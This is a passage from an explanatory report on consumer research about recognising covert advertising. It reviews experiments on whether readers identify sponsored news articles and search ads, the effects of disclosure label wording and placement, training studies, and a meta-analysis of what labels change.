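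- The message. Some features give away a commercial purpose. Yang, in *How do consumers respond to influencer discount codes?*, treats a discount code in an Instagram post as one of these, and designed an experiment with 353 people to study it with and without a sponsorship disclosure. The form of a brand's appearance, in words or in a picture, is another feature that may matter.
- The label. Its presence, wording and position all affect whether people learn from it that the content is advertising.
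- The situation. This includes the device someone reads on and "ad-context congruence", meaning how closely the advertisement fits the content around it. An article about mattresses fits better in a health section than among the election results.
- The person. Readers differ in how able and how motivated they are to work out what they are reading, and in what they know about advertising and news.

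These causes can work together along the model's two routes to recognition, through the label or through the content and its surroundings. Participation Pool's consumer guide, *Covert ads in the era of digital marketing*, calls these routes disclosure-driven and context-driven, and notes that readers have to know something about the publisher or advertiser to look for a label. *Effects of Disclosure, Placement Type and Ad-Context Congruence* reports an experiment designed to compare the two routes by varying whether there was a label, whether the brand appeared in text or in a picture, and how well the advertisement matched its context.

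When an ad closely resembles the content around it, readers mostly can't use context to recognize the persuasion. If the mattress article reads like the rest of the health section, readers can identify it as an ad only by its label.

Amazeen and Bucy used two national surveys to study procedural news knowledge, which is a working understanding of how news organizations operate, such as who decides what to publish. People with more of this knowledge were better at identifying native advertising and fabricated news. They might also be more educated or read more carefully, so the surveys can't establish that teaching people how newsrooms work would make them better at identifying either one.

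Wojdynski and Evans offer these as potential causes but don't say how much each one matters. Their model helps researchers decide what to test, but it can't predict how many readers will recognize a particular article as advertising. It also makes failed experiments too easy to explain away, because a researcher who finds that a label made no difference can always blame the readers' motivation or the surrounding page.

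### Whether people can learn to notice

Training could teach people to distinguish persuasion from other content, or it could make them suspicious of everything. Either effect would lead them to report more hidden advertisements, so researchers must also test them on honest or ordinary messages to learn whether their judgment has improved.

In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues taught people to distinguish advertisements that use legitimate authorities, such as an expert speaking about her own field, from those that use illegitimate ones, such as an actor in a doctor's coat praising a painkiller. After the training, advertisements with illegitimate authorities became less persuasive and those with legitimate ones became more persuasive. General suspicion would have made both kinds less persuasive, so the training had improved people's ability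 to tell them apart.

In a second experiment, the effect extended to advertisements that people had not seen in training, lasted beyond the session, and appeared outside the laboratory, so participants were probably not just telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. A third experiment found that the training worked best when the researchers first showed people that an advertisement had fooled them. People who believed that only others are fooled had less reason to apply what they learned. The experiments measured how persuasive people found undisguised advertisements, so they don't show whether training would help someone notice a sponsored article.

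*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) examined something closer to hidden persuasion. Microtargeting means fitting a message to the recipient's personal characteristics. People may recognize such a message as an advertisement without realizing that the advertiser chose this version for them.

The researchers recruited women aged 18 to 40 in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of 284. Each woman saw ten advertisements for beauty products. Five targeted extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five targeted introverts, with slogans such as "Beauty isn't always about being on show". She said whether each one was targeted at her.

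Before this task, half the women filled in an eight-item questionnaire about extraversion and learned how they compared with other people. The rest, the control group, did the same with an unrelated questionnaire about how they got on with technology. The women who had filled in the extraversion questionnaire judged 90% of the advertisements correctly, and the control group 64%.

A second experiment, with 544 participants, tested parts of the training separately. Some participants only read a description of a personality trait, and others also filled in the questionnaire about it. Nobody received feedback before judging the advertisements.

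| What participants did beforehand | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1: technology questionnaire and feedback | 64% |
| Experiment 1: extraversion questionnaire and feedback | 90% |
| Experiment 2: read about affinity for technology | 70% |
| Experiment 2: read about affinity for technology and filled in its questionnaire | 67% |
| Experiment 2: read about extraversion | 72% |
| Experiment 2: read about extraversion and filled in its questionnaire | 83% |

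Reading about extraversion barely helped people, even though it hinted at the advertisers' strategy. They improved when they also had to think about how extraverted they were. This is a little like Campbell and Kirmani's finding that general thoughts about tactics did not arouse suspicion. In both cases, people had relevant information but did not apply it to the situation they faced.

The gain can't have come from general suspicion. Each woman saw five advertisements that matched her personality and five that did not, so her accuracy was the average of her hit rate and the share of non-matching advertisements she correctly rejected:

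accuracy = ½ × (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate)

If a woman answered yes every time, her hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be 100%, and her accuracy would be 50%. At 64% accuracy, the hit rate was 28 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, and at 90% it was 80 points above. If the women made both kinds of error equally often, d′ rose from about 0.7 to about 2.6.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also checked for the improvement using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), calculated from participants' confidence in each answer. The AUC is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen targeted advertisement as more likely to be targeted than a randomly chosen untargeted one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, and it does not depend on how readily the person calls advertisements targeted. The improvement appeared on this measure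 in both experiments.

Some of the improvement, however, may reflect better self-knowledge, or just knowledge of the questionnaire result, rather than a better ability to recognize targeted advertising. To answer correctly, a woman had to work out which personality an advertisement was for and know which personality the researchers had assigned to her, and the feedback told her the second. The researchers scored her answers against the same questionnaire, so a mildly extraverted woman who thought of herself as an introvert would have many answers marked wrong until the feedback corrected her. Consistent with this, the largest gains came from moderately extraverted women, who had done badly in the control group.

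The instructions also made detection easier by telling participants that the advertisements targeted different personality types. Someone scrolling through her phone isn't told this. She would have to suspect targeting, guess which of her characteristics the advertiser had used, and think about that characteristic when she saw the advertisement. The researchers say that a practical tool would have to cover the most relevant characteristics, and that they don't yet know whether better detection protects people from the advertisements' influence.

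Training with videos has also produced gains, though for misinformation. Popular Science's *These psychologists found a better way to teach people to spot misinformation* describes work by Roozenbeek and colleagues in which people who watched short clips about manipulation techniques identified those techniques better than people who had not. The clips also helped them tell trustworthy content from untrustworthy content, so the training probably improved discrimination here too. But learning to spot scare tactics may not help a viewer recognize that the mattress article is paid for, because the article is calm and accurate.

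The evidence for using simple reminders of persuaders' motives as training is weaker. In notes on Campbell and Kirmani, Chen Xing recommends reminding consumers of these motives before they enter a shop, because this can overcome the effects of being busy. That should increase suspicion, but the experiments do not show that busy customers became better at telling honest compliments from calculated ones. Isaac and Grayson found that one-sided and balanced prompts had different effects, which suggests that the wording of a reminder could determine whether people learn to judge persuasion attempts or only to distrust them.

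### How well the evidence supports each trigger

Labels have attracted the most experiments of any trigger, and their effects vary so much with wording and position that no single rank would fit them. The other triggers rank as follows, from the best supported to the weakest:

1. An accessible motive. Campbell and Kirmani produced suspicion both through the timing of a compliment and through an unrelated reminder, and they found the suspicion in people's thoughts as well as their ratings. It is rare for two such different manipulations to agree.
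2. Suspicious features of the message. Vague comparisons, self-interested sources and conspicuous bids for attention all point the same way. Most of this evidence concerns open advertising, so it may not carry over to messages without such features.
3. Free attention. The effect is clear when the motive is hard to see, but onlookers differ from customers in other ways, and people seem to correct for slogans without effort.
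4. Personal disposition. Kirmani found a difference between cautious and gain-seeking people only for moderate signs of manipulation, and the link with news knowledge comes from surveys.

This ranking is discouraging for detecting covert persuasion, because someone who hides the source of a message also hides the motive and removes the suspicious features. The target must then rely on spare attention and disposition, the two triggers with the weakest evidence.

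### When noticing raises trust

*Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) reports four studies in which using persuasion knowledge made people find a persuader and its offer more credible. This challenged most researchers' assumption that using persuasion knowledge makes people think worse of the persuader. The result depended on the tactic, since thinking about a tactic can increase people's trust if they regard it as credible.

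Kellogg Insight's *How to make ads that even savvy customers trust* notes that customers tend to find some tactics manipulative. It suggests that a company that wants to avoid scepticism might do better to mention its high ratings from *Consumer Reports* than to stress that a sale price will end soon. Both are attempts to sell, but a shopper who asks herself why the company is quoting the magazine may conclude that it received a good rating, which it could not have written itself. Asking why the company stresses the deadline leads her to think that it wants her to hurry.

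This fits the change-of-meaning principle, under which the new meaning need not be worse. It also fits the camera experiment, in which the same vague comparison looked less manipulative when it came from an independent source.

People can be wrong about which tactics are credible, though, and persuaders can exploit their mistakes. A company might pay for a favourable ranking, or quote the only one of ten reviewers who liked its product. A shopper who thinks carefully about the tactic and trusts it would then be worse off than one who ignored it.

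## How often readers recognize sponsored articles and search ads

Fortune (2014) reported a survey in which Contently, a content-marketing company, asked 542 people what the label "Sponsored Content" meant. Half thought that a sponsor had paid for the article and influenced it, but a fifth thought that an editorial team had produced it and that the sponsor's money had only made it possible. These answers cast doubt on a 2013 remark, also reported by Fortune, that readers "get the drill". The remark came from Lewis Dvorkin, who led the expansion of BrandVoice, the sponsored-article programme at the business magazine *Forbes*.

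Contently's respondents only had to interpret a label, but people reading a news site must also notice the label and connect it with the article, and few do. In American experiments that gave adults no warning, about one in ten recognized a sponsored article as advertising. Studies that used search results or a mixture of advertisements found recognition rates between 37% and 68%.

### Experiments with sponsored articles

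The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments by Wojdynski and Evans. In one, 242 people read a page with an ordinary news story and a native advertisement that quoted an executive of an invented company. The researchers tested 12 versions of the advertisement, combining four labels ("advertising", "sponsored by", "brand voice" and "presented by") with three positions on the page. Only 17 readers (7%) identified it as advertising. In the other experiment, which used eye tracking, 17% did.

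Of the 242 readers, 17 recognized the advertisement. Readers were seven times as likely to recognize it when its label contained "advertising" or "sponsored" as when it said "brand voice" or "presented by". If each wording had the same number of readers, about 15 of the 17 saw one of the clear wordings and two saw a vague one. About 12% of those shown a clear wording would then have recognized the advertisement, so most still missed it. Because so few people recognized it, the true ratio could be a good deal smaller or larger than seven.

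Wojdynski's *The Deceptiveness of Sponsored News Articles* (2016) reports an online experiment with 343 people that varied how close the label was to the sponsored article, how prominent it was, how clearly it was worded, and whether it included the sponsor's logo. According to Amazeen and Wojdynski, fewer than 20% of participants recognized the article as advertising. Prominent labels and logos both increased recognition, but the logo also led more people to mistake the label for a separate display ad. Readers who make this mistake know that a company has advertised on the page but still take the article for news.

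The best estimate for the general public comes from Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, in which 9% of readers recognized a bank's article about smartphone banking as advertising. The polling company YouGov ran the experiment in January and February 2017 with a representative sample of American adults, whose average age was 48.

Amazeen and Wojdynski reported this experiment in two papers, which can easily be mistaken for studies of two separate national samples. Their 2018 paper on labels reports a sample of 800. Their 2019 paper on reader characteristics reports a sample of 738 and also says that fewer than one in ten recognized the article as advertising. According to a note in the 2019 paper, its data come from 24 conditions of the larger experiment, which are the versions of the page with a sponsorship label. The other 62 people saw the article as ordinary news with a display advertisement.

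The 24 versions combined three wordings, two levels of prominence, two logo conditions (with or without the bank's logo), and two kinds of publisher (an established newspaper or the online-only Vox). Each rate below is an average across the other features.

| Feature of the label | Readers who recognized the advertising |
|---|---|
| Wording: "partner content" | 3.4% |
| Wording: "sponsored content" or similar | 9.8% |
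| Wording: "paid advertisement from" and the sponsor's name | 12.0% |
| Small, light grey text | 5.5% |
| Large text on a red background | 11.0% |
| No logo | 6.6% |
| Logo | 10.5% |

The wording made the largest difference, and the difference for the logo could be due to chance. Even so, 88% of the people whose page said "paid advertisement from" did not identify the article as advertising, though some may have thought the question was about display advertisements.

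The recognition rates in Amazeen's later experiments, 20% online in 2018 and 22% among students in 2019, include readers she had warned to expect questions about the source. Based on her published figures, the estimated rate among the other readers was about 10% online, assuming groups of equal size, and about 15% among the students, or roughly four people out of 26. Without the warning, her online participants did about as well as the national sample of the year before.

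### Native and ordinary advertisements

Hyman and Franklyn tested 16 native advertisements, 5 ordinary advertisements and 8 pieces of news or editorial content from several platforms. Among respondents, 37% thought the native advertisements were paid content, compared with 81% for the ordinary advertisements.

These two figures show how much harder the native format makes the judgement, even without the false-alarm rate. Respondents' false alarms came from the same unpaid articles whichever kind of advertisement they were judging. The false-alarm rate therefore cancels out when one value of d′, the measure of how well people tell two kinds of content apart, is subtracted from the other:

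d′(ordinary) − d′(native) = z(0.81) − z(0.37) = 0.878 − (−0.332) ≈ 1.21

This is about as large as the whole d′ of Amazeen's online participants. The estimate is rough because some advertisements within each group must have been much easier to recognize than others.

Hyman and Franklyn's 37% is about four times the rate in the national experiment. The two studies asked different questions, and the mix of formats probably also matters, since not every native advertisement is a 500-word article in the style of a newspaper.

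### Search ads and the Federal Trade Commission's study

A search ad is a link that a company pays a search engine to show with its results. Search ads resemble native advertising because they look much like unpaid results, and regulators have treated the two together. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, tested whether consumers recognize both in *An Exploration of Consumers' Advertising Recognition in the Contexts of Search Engines* (2017).

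FTC staff and their consultants observed 48 people in a laboratory in Maryland in November and December 2014. The participants used eight sets of real web pages, half on a desktop computer and half on a phone. Four sets were search results from Google and Bing, and four contained native advertising from *Time*, Yahoo, the *Chicago Tribune* and the lifestyle magazine *Gear Patrol*. The staff made a second version of every set with better labels. They enlarged or darkened the text, moved labels closer to where people start reading, and replaced terms such as "Sponsored" with "Ad".

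Participants thought aloud as they looked at the pages. The moderator waited until the last set to ask whether anything was an advertisement, and also asked about ordinary items to hide the study's purpose. Coders then judged from each participant's remarks whether that person had recognized each advertisement.

On average, participants recognized about 47% of the advertisements with the original labels and about 68% with the improved ones, an increase of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 27). The increase was 23 points for native advertisements and 19 for search ads, and it was nearly the same on phones as on computers.

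The pooled increase is fairly reliable because each participant saw many advertisements, but the results for any single advertisement are imprecise. Usually only 24 people saw each version of an advertisement. If half of them recognized it, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, and two versions would need to differ by about 28 points for the difference to stand out from chance. The staff also changed several features of each label at once, so the study can't show which change helped.

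The improvement is less certain for search ads than for native ads. Coders marked recognition as unclear when nothing a participant said showed whether she had recognized the ad. About three quarters of the gain for search ads came from fewer unclear cases. Some participants may have recognized the paid links all along, and the better labels may only have prompted them to say so. For native ads, the whole gain came from fewer clear failures to recognize them.

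The FTC also did not test whether people mistook unpaid content for advertising. This matters for search because some participants called any result that promoted a company or its products an "ad", whether or not the company had paid for it. The 48 participants were well educated, and more than 62% had at least a college degree. Talking about a page for a researcher probably also made them look at it more carefully than they would at home.

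Results for search ads were more favourable in a field experiment by Sahni and Nair, which compared what people clicked and bought on a restaurant search site when ad labels were more or less noticeable. If people don't realize that a link is an ad, a more noticeable label should change what they do. Sahni concluded that people who respond to these ads can recognize them in their usual format (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2018).

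His conclusion could be true even if readers in general are poor at recognizing advertising, because it applies to people who respond to the advertisements. Someone choosing a restaurant has good reason to look closely at a listing, while someone reading an article to pass the time has less reason to ask who paid for it. Sahni and Nair also inferred recognition from behaviour, so their experiment doesn't produce a percentage to compare with the FTC's.

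The advertisements still had some effect when people recognized them. People who saw a restaurant's advertisement but didn't click on it were much more likely to call the restaurant than people who saw no advertising.

### The rates side by side

The table lists the studies in order of data collection where the year is known. For the others it gives the latest possible year.

| Source | Data collected | Participants | Content and label | How researchers counted recognition | Rate |
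|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, original labels | 2014 | 48 web users | Search and native ads with the labels then in use | Coders judged spoken remarks | about 47% |
| FTC, improved labels | 2014 | The same 48 | The same ads with clearer labels | Coders judged spoken remarks | about 68% |
| Wojdynski and Evans at the University of Georgia | By 2015 | 242 readers | News-style advertisement; four wordings, three positions | Reader identified it as advertising | 7% |
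| Wojdynski and Evans at the University of Georgia, eye tracking | By 2015 | A smaller group | Sponsored article; label at top, middle or bottom | Reader identified it as advertising | 17% |
| Wojdynski | By 2016 | 343 people online | Sponsored news article; label varied in four ways | Reader identified it as advertising | under 20% |
| Hyman and Franklyn | By 2016 | Online respondents | 16 native ads from several platforms | Respondent thought it was paid content | 37% |
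| Amazeen and Wojdynski | 2017 | 738 US adults | Bank's article; 12 versions of the label | Yes-or-no question, then open questions | 9% |
| Amazeen, online | 2018 | 565 people, including controls | Bank's or ice cream maker's article; "Sponsored Content by" | Listed thoughts, then questions | 20% |
| Amazeen, students | 2019 | 82 students, including controls | The same articles and label | Listed thoughts, then questions | 22% |

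The low rates come from studies where people read an article for its content and answered questions afterwards. The high rates come from studies where people judged many items or talked about the page as they looked at it. The first kind of study is a better guide to what people recognize when reading the news, and so to the case of the woman who read the mattress article. The second kind tells us more about what people are able to recognize.

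### Where readers look

Wojdynski and Evans used eye tracking to find out whether readers miss labels because they never look at them. Only 40% of readers looked at a label at the top of the page, compared with 90% for one in the middle of the article and 60% for one at the bottom. This surprised the researchers, because regulators had recommended putting the label at the top.

Readers were also more likely to recognize the article as advertising when the label was in the middle. In a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another by way of a third, Wojdynski and Evans found that visual attention linked the label's position to recognition. A label in the middle seems to work better at least partly because readers are more likely to see it.

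However, most readers who looked at the label still did not recognize the article as an advertisement. If each label position had the same number of readers, 63% of all readers looked at the label but only 17% recognized the advertising, so at least 46% looked at the label and missed the advertising.

The FTC's eye tracking suggests that a label at the top can fail because readers don't look at it. Participants began with the headlines, and few looked at the top right-hand corner of a page or group of advertisements. On the *Time* page, most looked at "Around the Web" in the upper left corner of a box of links, but only a handful looked at "Sponsored Content" in the upper right. On the *Gear Patrol* page, the improved label for a Subaru advertisement was above a picture of the car, away from the headline. Of the eight people who saw this version and did not recognize the advertisement, seven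 apparently never looked at the label.

When FTC staff moved a label on Yahoo from the top right of the page to just above the article's headline, most participants looked at it. Wojdynski and Evans found a lower rate, 40%, for labels at the top. The results may differ because "top" can mean the edge of the page or the line above the headline, and readers may skip one and see the other. The FTC staff also made the label easier to read, which may explain part of the difference. Both studies fit the idea that people see a label when it is where they already look as they read.

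On the *Chicago Tribune* page, a well-placed label did not stop some readers from taking the article for news. The FTC changed the label from "Brand Publishing" to "Paid Post", and most of the people who still made this mistake had apparently looked at the new label. The FTC suggests that "Paid Post" was too unclear to overcome the impression that a well-known newspaper had written the article.

How long people look at an advertisement is a poor guide to whether they recognize it as advertising. Participants in the FTC study spent 21% less time looking at advertisements with improved labels. Recognition does not seem to explain the reduction, which was no smaller once the analysis took recognition into account.

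Comparisons of native and ordinary advertisements also suggest that readers can give a native advertisement plenty of attention because they find it interesting, without asking what it is. In *The Processing of Native Advertising Compared to Banner Advertising*, De Keyzer, Dens and De Pelsmacker tracked the eyes of 90 people on Facebook and found that a native advertisement attracted more and longer attention than a banner. On news pages, native advertisements get more clicks than display advertisements in the same position, but less visual attention.

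### The page and the device

Some native advertisements are easy to recognize. When participants in the FTC study followed a link on the *Time* page to an article about burglaries, they left *Time*'s own site for a page promoting ADT's home security systems. A substantial majority recognized the page as an advertisement even though it had no label. Many also recognized a Yahoo item about "shocking" relief for knee and shoulder pain with its original label. Participants were much less likely to recognize the car review in *Gear Patrol* and the article about hair loss in the *Chicago Tribune*, which resembled what those publications normally print.

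A study's recognition rate depends heavily on which article the researchers choose. The bank-sponsored article that Amazeen and Wojdynski used was about Americans' attachment to their smartphones, an ordinary subject for a newspaper. An article that urged people to open an account would very likely have produced a rate well above 9%, however it was labeled.

A phone may make recognition harder because its small screen makes reading more effortful. Amazeen assigned her 82 students at random to an iPhone or a desktop computer with a 22-inch monitor. Only 5% of the phone users recognized the advertising, compared with 23% of the computer users. (Both groups include people who saw the article without a sponsor's label.)

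These percentages correspond to about two of 39 phone users and ten of 43 computer users. Amazeen also found that 9% of students who were warned and used a phone recognized the advertising, compared with 12% of students who were not warned and used a computer. She concluded that motivation does not make up for the difficulty of reading on a phone, but the 9% appears to be one student out of eleven. The figures imply that about seven of the 18 students who were warned and used a computer recognized the advertising.

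In her online experiment, 6.5% of people on phones or tablets recognized the advertising, compared with 14% of people on computers. The difference could be due to chance, since only about 5% of the participants used a mobile device. People also chose their own devices, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The FTC found no general disadvantage for phones. Google's original labels for the ads above its search results seemed to work better on a phone, perhaps because they contrasted more clearly with the background.

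The phone effect is plausible but needs a larger experiment. If it is real, even the low rates in the table may overstate recognition in everyday reading. 95% of Amazeen's online participants used a computer, while more Americans now read news on a phone than on a computer.

### Which readers recognize more

In the national experiment, younger and better-educated people were more likely to recognize the bank's article as advertising. Amazeen and Wojdynski estimated these effects with logistic regression, which relates each characteristic to the odds of recognition while holding the others constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 9% chance means odds of about 0.10 (0.09 / 0.91).

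Each additional year of education multiplied the odds by 1.32, and each additional year of age multiplied them by 0.97. For a reader with a 9% chance of recognizing the article, the model implies the following changes:

Four more years of education: 0.099 × 1.32⁴ ≈ 0.30, a chance of about 23%

Thirty years younger: 0.099 ÷ 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.25, a chance of about 20%

These differences are large, though even the college-educated reader would miss the advertising about three times out of four. Men may have been more likely than women to recognize it, but that difference could be due to chance. Political party made no clear difference.

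Readers' characteristics seem to have mattered more than the design of the label. Nagelkerke's R², a rough measure of model fit that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.07 when the model included only the label's features and 0.23 when it also included age, education and the other reader characteristics.

Amazeen and Wojdynski found that people who used news media to get information were the most likely to recognize sponsored articles as advertising. Amazeen's later experiments support this, since people who expected questions about the article's source were much more likely to recognize the advertising. Wanting to know where an article comes from seems to help readers recognize advertising, even when a researcher has prompted them to think about the source.

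The effects of age and education are less certain. Amazeen's analysis of her online experiment included age, education, how often people read news, and how credible they found the *New York Times*, but only the advance warning had a statistically significant effect. Her participants were younger on average than the national sample, so there may have been too few older people to detect an effect of age.

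Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that younger people have learned to sort online content because they get more of their news there. Age could also affect the measurement. Participants answered the questions after a short unrelated task, with the article no longer in view, so older participants may have noticed the label and forgotten it. Younger people may also be readier to say that something is advertising, which would make them correct about sponsored articles more often without making them better at telling advertising from news. The national experiment can't rule this out, because its comparison group saw a real display advertisement rather than an ordinary news article.

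### Whether familiarity has raised the rates

When the University of Georgia announced its researchers' results, Wojdynski said it would be interesting to see how recognition changed over the next couple of years as the novelty wore off. Persuasion knowledge should grow with experience, so recognition rates should have risen.

In studies up to 2019, few readers recognized sponsored articles as advertising. Wojdynski and Evans found that 7% did in 2015, and a national experiment found 9% in 2017. In 2018, the figure was about 10% among Amazeen's online participants who received no warning. It was about 15% among her students the following year, but they were university students aged around 21, and both youth and education may help.

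Readers had many chances to learn in those years. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite an analysis in which 92% of the most-visited online news sites carried native advertising in 2015 and 2016. Labels also seem to have improved. The FTC cites a MediaRadar review in which the share of publishers' sites that failed to label native advertising clearly fell from 70% to 37% within a year. Recognition rates barely moved even so, which suggests that people learn little from sponsored articles they don't notice.

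Nobody appears to have repeated the national experiment recently, so the recognition rate for news articles in 2026 is uncertain. Social media users show signs of having adapted. *Blending In or Standing Out*, an August 2025 study of advertising cues, describes an evolving "native ad blindness", in which people scan quickly and recognize an advertisement from minimal signals. The study relates this to banner blindness, the habit of ignoring the parts of a page where advertisements usually appear.

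If people now pass over native advertisements in their feeds, they must be recognizing many of them, perhaps without thinking about it. That skill may not transfer to news sites. A social media feed repeats the same small advertising label hundreds of times a week, which gives people practice in spotting it. News sites use many different labels, and a reader may open only one sponsored article in a month.

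## What disclosure labels change

Most readers of a sponsored article miss its label or don't connect it with what they are reading. If the woman with the mattress article had seen and understood the grey line, she might have thought less of the mattresses, or she might have read on as before and remembered the company's name better. Regulators require labels so that people know when someone is advertising to them, but people may recognize an advertisement without resisting it.

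Early experiments on disclosure labels gave conflicting results. In a 2016 review, Boerman and van Reijmersdal concluded that people who notice a label tend to recognize the advertising, but they called the findings on brand attitudes and purchase intentions inconclusive. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues later combined the results of 61 papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (2020), which is still the broadest evidence on what labels do.

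### How the researchers combined the experiments

Eisend and colleagues looked for experiments in which some people saw sponsored content with a label and others saw it without. The content included product placement on television, advertorials, blog posts and advergames, which are free online games that promote a brand. They left out studies that only compared labels with each other, such as Wojdynski and Evans's eye-tracking work on label position.

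The researchers took 473 effect sizes from the 57 separate data sets in the 61 papers. Each one measures how much a label changed one outcome, such as how much people liked the brand.

The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted every result into a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive r here means that people who saw a label scored higher than people who didn't, and an r of 0 means that the label made no difference. If the two groups are the same size and half of all participants give a particular answer, r equals the difference between the proportions of each group that give it. An r of .255 for recognition would then mean that about 63% of people who saw a label called the content advertising, compared with 37% of those who didn't.

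The same r can describe much lower rates. If 17% of the people who saw a label recognized the advertising, and 2% of the others did, r would again be about .255. The meta-analysis therefore shows how much difference labels make, but it can't show how many readers notice an advertisement, so it doesn't contradict the low recognition rates on news sites.

Before averaging, Eisend and colleagues corrected the correlations for unreliable measurement. When people answer a questionnaire inconsistently, the noise hides part of any real effect. The usual correction is

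corrected r = observed r ÷ √reliability

where a reliability of 1 means that a scale has no noise. If the reliability is 0.80, an observed r of .20 becomes .22. The published averages are therefore a little larger than the effects the experiments observed.

The researchers also had to stop experiments with many measures from dominating the average. An experiment that measures brand attitude in five ways yields five effect sizes, but all five come from the same people. They used a multilevel model, which breaks each result down as follows:

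r = overall average + deviation of the data set + deviation of the single result

### The average effects

These are the main results. "Resistance" covers scepticism, critical thoughts and negative feelings about the sponsored content.

| Outcome | Data sets | Effect sizes | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of advertising | 19 | 50 | .255 |
| Understanding of persuasive intent | 17 | 63 | .257 |
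| Resistance | 10 | 32 | .110 |
| Credibility of the message or source | 26 | 82 | −.132 |
| Attitude to the brand | 33 | 89 | −.108 |
| Behavioural intention, such as planning to buy | 19 | 66 | −.023 (could be chance) |
| Naming the brand from memory | 12 | 31 | .104 (could be chance) |
| Picking the brand as one seen before | 4 | 6 | .286 |

Labels clearly helped people recognize advertising and understand its purpose. They also made the content less credible and the brand less likeable, but these effects were at most about half as large. If scores varied as much as they did in *Disclosure-Driven Recognition of Native Advertising*, a later Dutch experiment with seven-point scales, a label would on average raise recognition by about 0.7 points and lower brand attitude by about 0.2 points.

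The average effect on behavioural intention was close to zero. People may think slightly less of a brand without changing their plans, especially if they had no plan to buy anything.

The meta-analysis reports 278,791 participants in all, but most of its results are less firm than this total suggests. The result on behavioural intention accounts for nearly half of the participants (137,601). The result on brand attitude comes from 5,550 people, or about 170 per data set.

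### Why noticing an advertisement is not resisting it

Eisend and colleagues used a path model to study how a label lowers people's liking for a brand. In a path model, the researcher draws a diagram with arrows showing what might affect what, then uses the correlations to estimate the strength of each arrow while holding the other causes in the diagram constant.

In their diagram, a label can help people understand persuasive intent directly, or by first helping them recognize the advertising. The two routes add up to the average effect on understanding:

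Direct: .182

Through recognition: .255 × .294 = .075

Total: .182 + .075 = .257

About 30% of the label's effect on understanding therefore came through recognition. The model also gives the total effect of each kind of knowledge on what people remembered and how much they liked the brand:

| | Memory for the brand | Attitude to the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of advertising | .363 | −.023 (could be chance) |
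| Understanding of persuasive intent | .054 (could be chance) | −.326 |

People who recognized the advertising remembered the brand better than others did and liked it about as much. People who understood that it was meant to persuade them liked the brand less and remembered it no better.

The −.023 for recognition combines two effects that nearly cancel each other. Recognition makes understanding more likely, and understanding lowers liking:

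.294 × (−.326) = −.096

The total is −.023, so the other routes from recognition to liking must add up to about +.073. One of these routes is memory, because people tended to like the brands they remembered. Based on these estimates, someone who recognizes an advertisement without thinking about its purpose may like the brand slightly more.

This makes sense if recognizing an advertisement only means classifying it as one. A man who sees a mattress poster at a bus stop knows that it is an advertisement, but this gives him no reason to think badly of the mattress. To resist, he would have to consider what the company wants from him, judge whether the poster had affected him, and change his opinion to compensate. He may see no need to do that, and if he is looking for a mattress, he may welcome the information.

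In the path model, recognition was associated with more resistance (coefficient .325). People who recognized the advertising were more sceptical of the content, but on balance they didn't think less of the brand. An advertiser could accept that result, since readers can doubt an article and still remember who paid for it.

The model is less secure than it looks in the table. Only exposure to the label was randomized, not whether people recognized the advertising or understood its purpose. People who already disliked a brand may have been quicker to see a selling motive. Some of the questions used to measure understanding also asked about suspicion of ulterior motives. A suspicious answer is already partly a negative judgement, so it is very likely to correlate with disliking the brand.

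Several arrows in the model also rest on little data. The correlation between recognition and understanding comes from four effect sizes and 689 people. The model then treats all the averages as if they came from one sample of 717 people, which ignores how much results varied between experiments. The correlation of .104 between labels and naming the brand would be clearly significant in a single sample of that size, but it was not significant in the meta-analysis itself.

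### Three seconds or six

A television experiment found a similar difference between labels' effects on memory and on distrust. In *Sponsorship Disclosure*, Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens (2012) showed 116 participants an MTV programme about sneakers that contained product placement. Some participants saw no label, while others saw one for three or six seconds. The label read "This program contains advertising by", followed by the brand's name. Broadcasting rules at the time required labels to appear for at least three seconds.

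Viewers who saw the label remembered the brand better, however long the label stayed on the screen. They recognized the placement as advertising mainly when they saw the six-second label, and this recognition made them more critical of the placement. The more critical viewers then had a less favourable attitude to the brand.

So the shorter label improved memory for the brand without prompting much distrust. Viewers have to follow the story and notice the brand while reading the label, so three seconds may be enough time to take in the brand's name but not to think about why the brand is there. In Campbell and Kirmani's research, busy customers also lacked the attention to question a compliment.

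If this is right, a rule meant to protect viewers could give the advertiser free publicity. But if the three groups were equal in size, each had only about 39 people, so the difference between three and six seconds needs confirmation. Eisend and colleagues found no effect of duration across the experiments they combined, though they had at most 25 effect sizes for any one outcome.

### What the label says and who notices it

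The experiments used labels as vague as "Video supplied by" and as blunt as a warning that a brand was trying to influence the viewer. Eisend and colleagues compared the average effects of labels with and without particular features. The clearest differences in what people knew or remembered were these:

| Feature | Outcome | r with the feature | r without it | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
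| The label contains the word "advertising" | Recognition | .418 | .204 | 22 and 28 |
| The label names the persuasive intent | Understanding | .449 | .203 | 6 and 57 |
| All participants had noticed the label | Recognition | .396 | .209 | 11 and 39 |
| The label names the brand | Naming the brand from memory | .319 | −.040 | 11 and 20 |

Labels containing the word "advertising" increased recognition about twice as much as other labels did (r = .418 versus .204). In two equal groups where half of all participants recognized the advertising, the first figure would mean that 71% recognized it with a label and 29% without, and the second would mean 60% and 40%. The word also didn't seem to reduce credibility. The average effect on credibility was .008 for labels that used it and −.150 for the others, though the first average is based on only six effect sizes.

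One label that named the persuasive intent, shown before an advergame, read "This game contains advertising for [BRAND] to influence you". The large effect on understanding may mainly mean that participants could repeat what they had just read, as with the radio listeners in Wei and colleagues' experiment. It also comes from only six effect sizes.

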